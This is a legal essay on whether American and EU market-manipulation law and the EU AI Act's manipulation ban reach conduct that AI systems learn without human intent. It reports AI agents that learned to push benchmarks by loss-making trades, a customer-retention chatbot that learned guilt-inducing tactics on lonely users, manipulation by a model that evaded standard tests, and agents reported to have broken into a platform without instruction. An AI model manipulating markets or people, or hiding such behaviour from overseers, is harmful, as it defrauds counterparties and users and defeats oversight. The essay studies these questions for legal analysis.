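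Suppose a fund buys 50,000 shares in the last ten minutes of the day, and the closing price rises from $10 to $10.10. If the fund tracks an index calculated from closing prices, it has a good reason to buy then. If it holds a contract that pays out when the shares close above $10.05, it may have bought them only to trigger the payment. The exchange receives the same orders in both cases. A law against all trades that move prices would forbid most large investments, so lawmakers need another way to distinguish the two cases. The obvious one is to ask why the fund bought.

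The question of intent is difficult when a learning algorithm places the orders. In simulations by Rauterberg and his colleagues, an agent learned to move a benchmark by buying shares at a loss, but it had no reasons in the ordinary sense for doing so.

### Purpose in American securities law

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, explicitly refers to purpose. Section 9(a)(1), published on GovInfo under the title *Manipulation of security prices*, forbids fake trades, such as wash sales, in which a trader sells shares to himself, if their purpose is to create a "false or misleading appearance of active trading". Section 9(a)(2) forbids a series of real trades that raises or depresses a share's price, or creates active trading in it, if the trader's purpose is to induce other people to buy or sell. The typical offender buys steadily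 to make a dull share look attractive, waits for others to buy, and then sells to them.

Section 10(b) is broader. It forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks the SEC's rules, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids schemes to defraud in connection with buying or selling securities. Neither text mentions the defendant's state of mind, but the Supreme Court added a state-of-mind requirement in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist. After his death, the customers sued the firm's auditors, Ernst & Ernst. They accused the auditors only of carelessness, not of joining in the fraud. They said the auditors had failed to notice the president's rule that nobody else could open his mail, which had helped him hide the fraud.

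In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs under Section 10(b) must prove more than carelessness. They must prove scienter, which the Court described as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. It relied heavily on the word "manipulative", which it treated as a term of art for intentional conduct designed to deceive investors by controlling or artificially affecting prices. Four years later, in *Aaron v. SEC*, the Court applied the same requirement to the SEC's own cases under Section 10(b).

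*Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness could count as scienter. Appeals courts have generally accepted that it can, but they define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, which the defendant either knew about or could not have missed. This test is easy to apply to false statements. An executive who announces record profits without looking at the accounts is reckless about whether the announcement is true. It is harder to say what would make a purchase reckless, because a purchase is neither true nor false.

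Appeals courts also disagree about whether a real trade on an open market can be manipulative if the only thing wrong with it is the trader's purpose. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (2018) calls this the central question of manipulation law and describes a sharp split over it. In *Gaming The System*, Leder (2023) calls the two sides the "additional unlawful act" approach and the "intent-based" approach, and prefers the second.

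Courts that take the first approach require some deception beyond the trade itself, such as a wash sale or a false rumour. The law firm Akin Gump explains their reasoning: a real trade puts no false information into the market. The buyer pays real money and bears the loss if the price falls. Under the intent-based approach, which the SEC has long favoured, a trade can mislead by itself because other people take it as a sign of what the trader thinks the shares are worth. In *Markowski v. SEC*, a brokerage had propped up the price of shares it had sold to the public. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* described the wrong as creating a "false appearance of genuine investor demand". A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision in 2001, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

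The intent-based approach seems better for human traders, because the alternative protects anyone who manipulates a price with enough real money. But it makes the whole case depend on what the trader was thinking.

### A man who did what the agent does

In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered the case of a human trader who behaved much like the benchmark agent. Neil Phillips helped run a British hedge fund. In October 2017 the fund paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any moment before the option expired in early January. In December the rate fell to 12.52 and then went back up.

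In the early hours of 26 December, South African time, when European and American markets were closed, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to start selling dollars for rand. He said his aim was to trade through 12.50, and he accepted whatever prices other traders were bidding. He sold $725 million in less than an hour. When the rate touched 12.499, he told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, and he appealed.

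The appeals court accepted that sometimes only intent distinguishes legitimate trading from manipulation. The trial judge had told the jury that Phillips had to have made his trades for the purpose of affecting the exchange rate and defrauding the other side of the option. Knowing that the trades would affect the rate was not enough. The judge also told the jury that the trades were not manipulative if Phillips would have made the same ones, at the same time and in the same manner, for a legitimate purpose, even if he also wanted to mislead people.

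Phillips argued that the jury should have been required to find that deception was his only purpose. His expert had testified that Phillips might have been buying rand to keep his exposure to the currency, which the fund would lose once the option paid out. The court rejected the sole-purpose test and upheld the conviction. It thought there was ample evidence of intent, most of it in Phillips's own calls and messages. In April 2026, his lawyers at Hecker Fink (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They asked which trades the statute covers and how far it applies abroad, but did not challenge the ruling on intent.

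A learning agent doesn't write messages about wanting to push a rate through a barrier. Without such messages, the prosecution would have had only the option and the size and timing of the trades as evidence, and each side would have had an expert to interpret it.

### Three kinds of intent in commodities law

Prosecutors charged Phillips under the Commodity Exchange Act. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Act, which covers many contracts whose value depends on commodities or currencies. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress amended the Act to add a ban on manipulative devices, modelled on Section 10(b). The CFTC's Rule 180.1 applies the ban to anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses such a device. The CFTC does not have to show any effect on prices. A criminal conviction also requires a wilful violation, so recklessness would not have been enough to convict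 Phillips.

Rule 180.2 preserves an older ban on price manipulation. The Second Circuit explained that the CFTC must prove that the defendant was able to influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it. Recklessness does not satisfy the intent requirement. But the CFTC does not have to prove fraud, so the rule can reach a trader who openly abuses a dominant position.

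A price is artificial if it does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Artificiality is hard to prove, and Beville and Rahill (2025) write in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* that it is especially hard when the effect on the price is brief or other trading obscures it. The CFTC ran into this problem when it sued the trading firm DRW. The firm had repeatedly placed bids during the short period that determined the daily settlement price of a contract it held, and it earned money when that price was higher. In 2018, after a trial, a judge in New York ruled for DRW. He found that the firm honestly believed the contract was worth more than it was bidding and would have been happy for someone to accept its bids.

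The ban on spoofing defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, according to CaseMine's *Seventh Circuit Re-Affirms “Spoofing = Fraud”*. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness isn't enough for spoofing either. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, considered the timing of that intent in *United States v. Smith* (2025). According to CaseMine's *“Spoofing” as a Stand-Alone Scheme to Defraud*, the government has to prove that when the trader placed the order, he intended to cancel it, but not that he would have cancelled whatever the market did.

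The same part of the Act also has a less well-known ban that better fits the benchmark agent. It forbids trading on a futures exchange with intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange determines settlement prices. A firm could break this rule without wanting to move a price, but only if someone disregarded a serious risk.

### How a program's design convicted its owner

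Algorithms can make intent easier to prove if a person specifies what they do. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two programs that placed both buy and sell orders. Suppose he wanted to buy copper slightly below the current price. A program would place a small order to buy at the lower price and then several large orders to sell. Other traders would see what looked like a large supply, lower their prices, and sell to him. The program would cancel the large orders and then do the same in reverse, so that he could sell at a higher price what he had just bought. The sequence took a fraction of a second.

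The design of Coscia's programs suggested that he never intended to trade the large orders. Traders cancel orders all the time, so he could say that he had quickly changed his mind. But the programs cancelled the large orders after a very short time, as soon as the small order had gone through, or if anybody began to accept one of the large orders. A trader who wants to sell copper is unlikely to instruct a computer to withdraw the offer when a buyer appears. The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy.

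The trading records supported this. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and only 0.08% of his large ones. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in November 2015, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in 2017. The court distinguished his programs from ordinary orders that cancel themselves under certain conditions, because traders who place those orders are willing to trade if the conditions allow it.

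If Coscia had instead trained a program on profit alone and it had discovered the same trick, the programmer could testify only that Coscia had asked for a profitable program. The software would contain no instruction to cancel orders when a buyer appeared, only a large set of numbers that produced that behaviour. Prosecutors would still have the trading records, and the Second Circuit cited *Coscia* with approval for the idea that highly unusual trading patterns can support a finding of intent. But the patterns in the actual case helped to show what Coscia was thinking because he had commissioned a decoy, and if he had never thought of one, they would be evidence of what the program had learned in training.

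### Effects and reasons in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation mainly by its effects. Under Article 12(1)(a), a transaction or order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. It is also manipulative if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The provision does not mention intent. By contrast, Article 12(1)(c), on spreading false information, applies only if the person who spread it knew or ought to have known that it was false or misleading. This suggests that the drafters deliberately left a mental state out of Article 12(1)(a).

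Article 12(1)(a) gives traders a defence if they establish both that they acted for legitimate reasons and that their conduct conformed with an accepted market practice. A national regulator must have formally accepted the practice, and regulators have accepted very few, chiefly arrangements in which a company pays a broker to keep its shares easy to trade. Most honest traders therefore can't rely on this defence. They argue instead that their orders reflected genuine supply or demand and so sent no false signal. To show this, they usually have to explain why they traded, so their purpose is relevant as evidence even though it isn't an element of the violation.

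English courts reached a similar position under an earlier British statute. In 2004 Winterflood, a London firm that stood ready to buy and sell smaller companies' shares, made unusual trades that helped keep one company's share price artificially high while other people were running a scheme to inflate it. The financial regulator fined Winterflood £4 million and fined two of its traders. They argued that distorting the market counted as abuse only if they had acted for that purpose. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled against them. It held that a person's purpose could be relevant, but that the test was objective and the regulator did not have to prove that anyone intended to mislead or distort the market.

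In criminal law, a separate EU directive of 2014 requires member states to make intentional market manipulation a crime, at least in serious cases. Member states may go further. Some also require fault before they impose an administrative fine. In Germany, the regulator can fine people for manipulation only if they acted intentionally or with gross carelessness, although the EU definition of manipulation mentions neither. A European company's liability for manipulation that its AI system learned by itself may therefore depend on which country's regulator brings the case.

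### The benchmark agent under both systems

Suppose the agent belongs to a firm that has agreed to sell a client a million shares at the day's average price. Without anyone at the firm noticing, the agent raises that average by buying 50,000 shares at about $10.30, as in the earlier example. It loses $15,000 on those shares, but the higher average earns the firm an extra $100,000 from the client.

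Section 9(a)(2) would fit this conduct badly even if the agent had intent. The agent made a series of purchases and raised the price, but the section also requires a purpose of inducing others to trade. A person who made the same purchases would want to move the average, and would not need anyone else to buy or sell in response. The SEC might therefore have trouble proving that purpose even against a human.

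Under Section 10(b), the SEC would have to prove a manipulative act and scienter. In a court that requires an additional unlawful act, the case would probably fail on the first element, because the agent bought real shares and told no lies. A court that follows the intent-based approach would judge the purchases by the purpose behind them, and without a manipulative purpose the SEC could prove neither element. The firm intended to make a profit, but so does every honest trading firm. Rauterberg also thinks that both elements may be hard to prove for such algorithms.

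The counterfactual test in *Phillips* is easier to apply to software than to a person. An engineer could run the agent again in a simulated market without the contract. If it no longer bought the shares, that would be good evidence that it had bought them because of the contract. But the jury in *Phillips* had to decide whether an intent to deceive explained the trades, and the rerun would show only that the agent had learned to respond to a reward. If the contract concerned a commodity, a claim under Rule 180.2 would also fail, because nobody specifically intended to create an artificial price.

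Suppose a compliance officer tells the head of trading that the agent keeps buying at a loss whenever the firm has a contract tied to the average price, and the head of trading does nothing. The firm has consciously disregarded a serious risk that its orders are distorting the price its client pays, which sounds like recklessness under Rule 10b-5 or Rule 180.1.

The firm's lawyers would reply that if purpose is what makes an open-market trade manipulative, somebody must have that purpose, and people can't be reckless about their own purposes. A court could avoid this difficulty by treating the agent's strategy as the manipulative device, because it makes money by sending a false price signal, and then asking whether the firm used that device recklessly. The words of Rule 180.1 allow this reading. It is also the better reading in a civil case, since otherwise a firm could knowingly profit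 from manipulation as long as its software learned the strategy by itself. But a court guided by *Phillips* might still require purpose.

This argument works only if the warning is fairly specific. Any trading firm could know from the published simulations that a profit-maximising agent may learn to move a benchmark, but a judge might hesitate to call overlooking an academic paper an extreme departure from ordinary care. A firm that saw its own agent buying at a loss during tests would be in much more trouble. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises financial institutions to document what users of trading algorithms intend and to audit the algorithms regularly. This is good advice, but under a scienter rule a firm that audits its agent and ignores the result is worse off than a firm that never looked, unless a court decides that the second firm deliberately avoided the truth.

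The SEC may not have to prove scienter. In *Aaron*, the Supreme Court held that negligence is enough under Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids practices that operate as a fraud or deceit on a purchaser of securities. The client bought a million shares and paid $100,000 too much, and a careful firm would arguably have noticed why. The SEC would still have to persuade the court that undisclosed reasons for trading can deceive somebody. The section also protects only purchasers. If the firm had instead agreed to buy the client's shares at the average price, and its agent had learned to push the price down, the client would have lost just as much, but Section 17(a)(3) would not have protected it as a seller.

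A European regulator would have an easier case. The purchases probably gave a misleading signal about demand, because other traders would infer that somebody thought the shares were worth $10.30. They also arguably secured the price at an artificial level. The effect may have lasted only minutes, but in *IMC Securities* (C-445/09), a 2011 case under the previous EU rules, the Court of Justice held that a price doesn't have to stay at an abnormal level for any minimum time. If the average is a published benchmark that determines payments under financial instruments, the regulator could also rely on Article 12(1)(d), which covers any behaviour that "manipulates the calculation of a benchmark".

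The firm could reply that the demand was real, since it bought and paid for every share. American defendants make the same argument, and the European text doesn't fully rule it out, because whether demand is "false" depends partly on why someone is buying. But the European regulator could answer by pointing to the contract, the losses on the purchases and the rerun without the contract, without having to connect any of these to a person's state of mind.

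A firm that can't explain its model could not rely on the defence of legitimate reasons, because the firm has to establish those reasons. Even a full explanation would not help here, since it would show that the agent bought the shares to move the average, and no regulator has accepted that as a market practice. Being unable to explain the model is more of a problem for an innocent firm. If its agent had bought the same shares because it correctly predicted good news, and the firm happened to hold the same kind of contract, the pattern would look suspicious and the firm would need evidence that the demand was genuine. The best evidence might again be a rerun, this time showing that the agent would have bought the shares without the contract.

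The table shows how the firm would probably fare under each rule. The commodity rules assume that the contract falls within the CFTC's jurisdiction.

| Rule | Mental state | Before anyone noticed | After the firm ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Intent, or recklessness in most courts | Not liable | Arguable, if the court accepts open-market manipulation |
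| Section 17(a)(3) | Negligence | Arguable, if the client was a purchaser | Stronger, on the same condition |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Not liable | Arguable |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | Not liable | Liable only if the firm kept the agent running for that effect |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | None in the definition | Probably in breach, though some countries require fault for a fine | In breach, and a larger fine is likely |
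| EU criminal directive | Intent | No crime | A crime only if someone intended the manipulation |

### What scholars and regulators make of the gap

Gina-Gail Fletcher, an American law professor, argued in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that rules based on intent do not deter manipulation by algorithms, because firms have little reason to expect a penalty if regulators must prove a state of mind that may not exist. Rauterberg expects securities regulators to rely less on punishing individuals and more on rules set in advance that shape how trading systems behave, with lighter penalties and less interest in intent. He notes that a 2023 Senate bill would in effect have replaced scienter with negligence for people who deploy AI.

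Tom Lin of Temple University sees the same weakness but would rely more on enforcement. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, he thinks the present rules suit people with "discernable bad intentions", and he recommends heavier penalties for AI-related misconduct, with leniency for firms that tried to prevent it. That could encourage firms to be careful, but it doesn't help when the SEC can't prove a violation.

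Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, concludes that learning agents can manipulate markets "regardless of specific human intent". Although European law already looks at effects, he finds the EU's prohibitions uncertain and its system of liability and enforcement too fragmented. The German fault requirement supports his complaint about fragmentation. He proposes several layers of liability and a clearer definition of manipulation centred on harm. Such a definition would also remove some of the argument about whether real purchases can send false signals, though courts would have to distinguish harm from the ordinary losses that traders cause one another.

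In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that collusion or other manipulation by trading models might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". It pointed to the existing rules on market conduct and to the regime that holds senior managers accountable. Under that regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they ran, so a manager may still be held responsible even if they didn't know what a model was doing.

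More recent British statements have been less confident. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to supervise everything they did (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The same month Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, insisted that accountability for regulated activities and their outcomes must remain clear (Corporate Adviser, *Nikhil Rathi*). By October he was saying in a speech that AI had magnified the risk of market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). British regulators already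 have an effect-based test, but they have difficulty noticing the conduct and deciding which manager should have stopped it.

In the United States, the difficulty is the legal test itself. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* quotes Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, who writes that the law of manipulation has always assumed somebody who means to mislead other traders, and that AI agents threaten this assumption "in a particularly direct way". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform without human instruction. Hall then asked, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, whether anything could substitute for scienter if a similar incident happened in the securities markets. The CFTC is building its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Such a system might well detect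 an agent that buys at a loss whenever its owner has a benchmark contract. But to penalise the owner under Rule 180.1, the CFTC would still have to prove that someone at the firm had meant this to happen or had recklessly let it continue.

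## Does the EU AI Act ban manipulation that a system taught itself?

American law on market manipulation is hard to apply to learned conduct because it assumes a manipulator with a purpose. EU legislators wrote the 2024 AI Act with software in mind, and manipulation is the first practice it prohibits. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's decisions, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The word "purposefully" seems to require that someone meant to manipulate, but "effect" seems to make that unnecessary. The European Commission thinks the ban covers manipulation that no human intended. However, its view doesn't bind the courts, and the significant-harm requirement would exclude most of what the retention assistant does.

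### What the ban covers

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which divide the ban into four conditions. Someone must supply or use an AI system, the system must use a prohibited kind of technique, the technique must have the aim or effect of distorting behaviour, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists a fifth condition: a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm.

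Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is the body that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer is the body that uses the system professionally. A company that builds its own retention assistant and uses it on its customers is both. If the company buys the assistant from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer, and the ban applies to each within its own responsibilities.

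The Act exempts research and testing before release, so engineers can experiment with manipulative techniques in a laboratory. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the retention assistant learned its tactics from real customers. The European Commission also expects providers and deployers to continue monitoring a system after release, which matters if the system keeps learning.

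A prohibited technique can be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work beyond a person's consciousness. The standard example is an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. The guidelines also include influence that people notice without being aware of how it works or what it does to their decisions. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez et al., 2023) had proposed a very similar definition. On this view even the assistant's question about the subscriber's evenings might be subliminal, because she reads every word but doesn't know that training selected the question for people like her. That would help a regulator, since the Act doesn't require subliminal techniques to be purposeful. But it stretches the word a long way, because it could also cover an ordinary sales pitch, which few of us know the workings of either.

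Manipulative techniques need not be hidden. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, covers influence that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so the legislators did not adopt Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is always covert. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

The Act takes its test of material distortion from consumer law, so the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, a technique that is capable of doing this is enough. Authorities should normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they may consider specific individuals when the manipulation is so personalised that the average member is a poor guide. Being able to consider individuals is an advantage over the dark-pattern rules, which leave unclear whether a tactic that reaches only a few users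 can make an interface unlawful.

### How "in order to" became "effect"

The Commission's first proposal, from April 2021, was much narrower. It banned only subliminal techniques, and only if a system used them "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A recital confirmed that this meant an intention to distort. The ban would not have covered the retention assistant, which uses ordinary sentences and whose makers had no such intention.

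In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft's requirements of intent and individual harm. They suggested that a cynic might think the Commission cared more about the rhetoric of the bans than their practical effect.

In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, replaced "in order to" with wording that covered systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed banning "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. It also proposed protecting groups as well as individuals, and replacing physical or psychological harm with the broader "significant harm", which can be financial. The final text combines these changes.

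Lawyers can use this history on either side. The legislators deliberately dropped a phrase that required intent, which suggests that they wanted to reach unintended manipulation. But the Parliament chose to put "purposefully" before "manipulative or deceptive techniques". Recital 29 doesn't settle the matter, because it says only that a provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. Someone can intend to manipulate without intending any harm, as Janice's father did when he made her feel guilty about going to New York.

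### Whose purpose?

"Intent" can mean intending the technique, the distortion or the harm. The table compares the Act's wording on each with the Commission's reading.

| What someone might intend | Wording | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| To use a manipulative technique | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | No human has to intend it |
| To distort people's behaviour | "the objective, or the effect" | Not required |
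| To cause harm | Recital 29 says this intention is unnecessary | Not required |

Only the reading of "purposefully" is seriously open to dispute. A company could argue that the word has its ordinary meaning, so some person must have chosen to manipulate. The word "effect" would still have a use on this reading. Suppose a firm tells its chatbot to flatter people so that they enjoy talking to it, and some of them then take out loans they would otherwise have refused. The firm meant to use flattery but not to change anyone's financial decisions, and the ban could still apply because of the effect. Other language versions also support the company's argument, and all are equally authentic. The German text uses *absichtlich* ("intentionally") and the French uses *délibérément* ("deliberately"), and it is odd to say that a training process did something deliberately.

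The European Commission's guidelines read "purposefully" as a description of the technique. Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The guidelines state that the ban covers systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn such techniques because its training data contain many examples of them (the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this point) or because the techniques raise its score when people rate its answers. The guidelines say much the same about deception, which a system may learn because it improves performance, a description that fits the retention assistant almost exactly.

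The Act's wording gives this some support. The grammatical subject of "deploys" is the AI system, not the company. The Act also defines AI systems as pursuing "explicit or implicit objectives", and the Commission infers that a system can have an implicit manipulative objective that nobody programmed. Accepting this doesn't require believing that software has a mind. It would be enough to accept Klenk's idea that an aim can be a function, or the condition proposed by Pepp and co-authors that a tendency to bypass people's reason helps explain why the behaviour is there. Whether a system can have intent in any stronger sense is a separate question.

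To me, the Commission's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better than the company's, because a ban that required a human manipulator would not cover the manipulation most distinctive of AI.

 

But a court could easily disagree. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the highest fines, which is hard to square with a broad reading of "purposefully".

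The dispute matters less for deception if the Commission is right that "purposefully" qualifies only "manipulative" in the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Commission counts false information as a deceptive technique if it has the effect of deceiving people. But the phrase reads more naturally if "purposefully" covers both adjectives.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed definitions of these terms that consider a system's incentives, its intent and how covert its influence is. It also proposed that the ban protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, since a system can change what people want before it changes what they do. It defined an informed decision as one that involves comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and no manipulation. The last element makes the definition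 circular if a court uses it to identify manipulation. The guidelines avoid this problem, but under them an informed decision still requires an understanding of how the system may affect one's behaviour, which hardly any chatbot customers have.

### Incidental manipulation and reasonable safeguards

The European Commission's guidelines make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". They do not treat a system that behaves this way as using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as its provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines treat hallucinations similarly. A chatbot that invents facts may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the chatbot is neither intended for nor used in sensitive fields such as health or elections.

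The guidelines don't define "incidental". The most sensible reading is that manipulation is incidental if its success with people doesn't explain why the system does it, as when a chatbot's clumsy wording happens to frighten a customer into staying. The line "I will miss you" wouldn't count as incidental, because training reinforced it for its effect on lonely subscribers. The Commission's own example of manipulation learned from training data is harder to fit with this reading, since a model may repeat a guilt trip from a novel even if training never reinforced the guilt trip for its effect on people. Perhaps the Commission thinks a pattern absorbed from many examples is too systematic to be incidental.

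If the exception doesn't apply to rewarded tactics, a careful provider can't use it to defend the retention assistant. But the provider's care still matters when assessing harm. Under the guidelines, it is particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the significant harm and whether it took appropriate measures against it. In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them into dangerous exercise. The ban applies even if the provider didn't intend this, because the chatbot can distort behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider failed to take appropriate measures.

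In practice, this standard is close to negligence. Under the guidelines, a provider would probably avoid liability if it could not have foreseen the harm or took reasonable precautions against it, but would probably be liable if it failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The expected precautions include safe design, testing before release, controls for users, clear information about the system's capabilities, and compliance with industry standards. A provider could meet many of these expectations and still fail to detect manipulation. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, standard tests showed little sign that a model had learned to manipulate 2% of its users.

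However, this defence has a weak legal basis. The Act requires that harm be "reasonably likely" or have occurred, but Article 5(1)(a) does not mention whether the provider was careful. In *CHS Tour Services*, the Court of Justice refused to let a travel agency excuse a misleading claim by showing that it had been diligent, and the guidelines themselves recommend interpreting the ban consistently with consumer law.

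An amendment from July 2026 gives critics of the defence another argument. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A provider breaches them if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaches them only if it uses the system for the purpose of generating the material.

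The amendment shows that the legislators know how to write a test based on foreseeability and safeguards, but they did not add one to Article 5(1)(a). The bans are worded so differently that it would be hard for a provider to argue convincingly that the legislators were confirming an approach the Commission already took. The amendment also sets different mental-state requirements for providers and deployers, which Article 5(1)(a) doesn't do.

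### How much harm is significant?

Most manipulation by chatbots will fall outside the ban because it doesn't do significant harm. The European Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says these can combine. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe and intense it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort would not normally be enough.

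These criteria leave it unclear whether small losses to many people count as significant harm. The number of victims is relevant, but the guidelines also say that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". A company that manipulates a million people into wasting €10 each costs them €10 million in total, yet it may not have significantly harmed any of them. American unfairness law is stricter here because the FTC can add small losses together.

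Harm that builds up over time should be easier to include. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected that the 2021 proposal seemed to be written for a single manipulative event with a single injury, although much digital manipulation works gradually. The guidelines say that psychological harm can accumulate without being immediately apparent. Their example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. But the guidelines place another companion app outside the ban. It is designed to seem human and keeps users more engaged, but is not likely to cause unhealthy dependency or serious harm. The two apps could have the same design and differ only in their effects on users.

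Another difficulty is that the ban's wording requires the harm to come from the distorted behaviour. If the retention assistant's question about a subscriber's evenings makes her miserable but she cancels anyway, her misery doesn't seem to count, because the assistant did not change her decision. If she stays, the relevant harm is whatever results from staying.

An authority must also show a plausible causal link, which is less than proof that the technique harmed a particular person. Providers aren't responsible for factors outside the system that they could not reasonably foresee or control. The guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in her personal life that the provider doesn't know about. The retention assistant's maker could make this argument if a lonely subscriber's health got worse, but the argument would be less convincing if she had told the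 chatbot she was lonely and it had used that information.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies without intent but has a high threshold, with some highly subjective elements. That seems fair, because the legislators removed most of the need to establish the manipulator's intent, but authorities still have to make difficult judgements about the victim's state of mind and how badly she has suffered.

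### Fines, and whether they require fault

A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky points out, the limit is whichever is lower. A retailer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €40 million up to €2.8 million.

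Under Article 99(7) of the Act, authorities setting a fine consider, among other things, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what technical and organisational measures the company had taken, and what it did to reduce the harm. As in consumer law, the company's state of mind can therefore affect the penalty even if it doesn't affect whether the company broke the law.

The Court of Justice might go further and require intent or negligence for any fine under the AI Act, as it did for fines under the EU's data protection law in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) in 2023. That law also lists the "intentional or negligent character" of an infringement among the factors for setting fines. If the Court read the AI Act the same way, a careful maker could avoid a fine for manipulation it had no way of noticing, but an authority could still order it to change or withdraw the system. The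 rules on fines would therefore be a better place for the Commission's concern about safeguards than the definition of the ban, because people would still be protected from a system whose maker was not to blame.

No fine or judgment under Article 5(1)(a) seems to have become public by early December 2026. Authorities have had only four months to enforce the ban, so the lack of cases is little evidence of how well it works. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the bans published in May, explains that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026. Member states were still choosing their authorities at the time. In the meantime, the Commission relied on other laws to scrutinise generative AI, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports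 that it opened a formal investigation under those laws in January.

The review did not recommend changing the ban on manipulation. Most member states saw no need to amend the list of prohibited practices, mainly because they had no experience of applying it. Some respondents to a public consultation worried about addictive design, AI companions and chatbots that offer mental health support. The Commission replied that the existing bans could cover the most harmful examples, and promised to monitor the rest.

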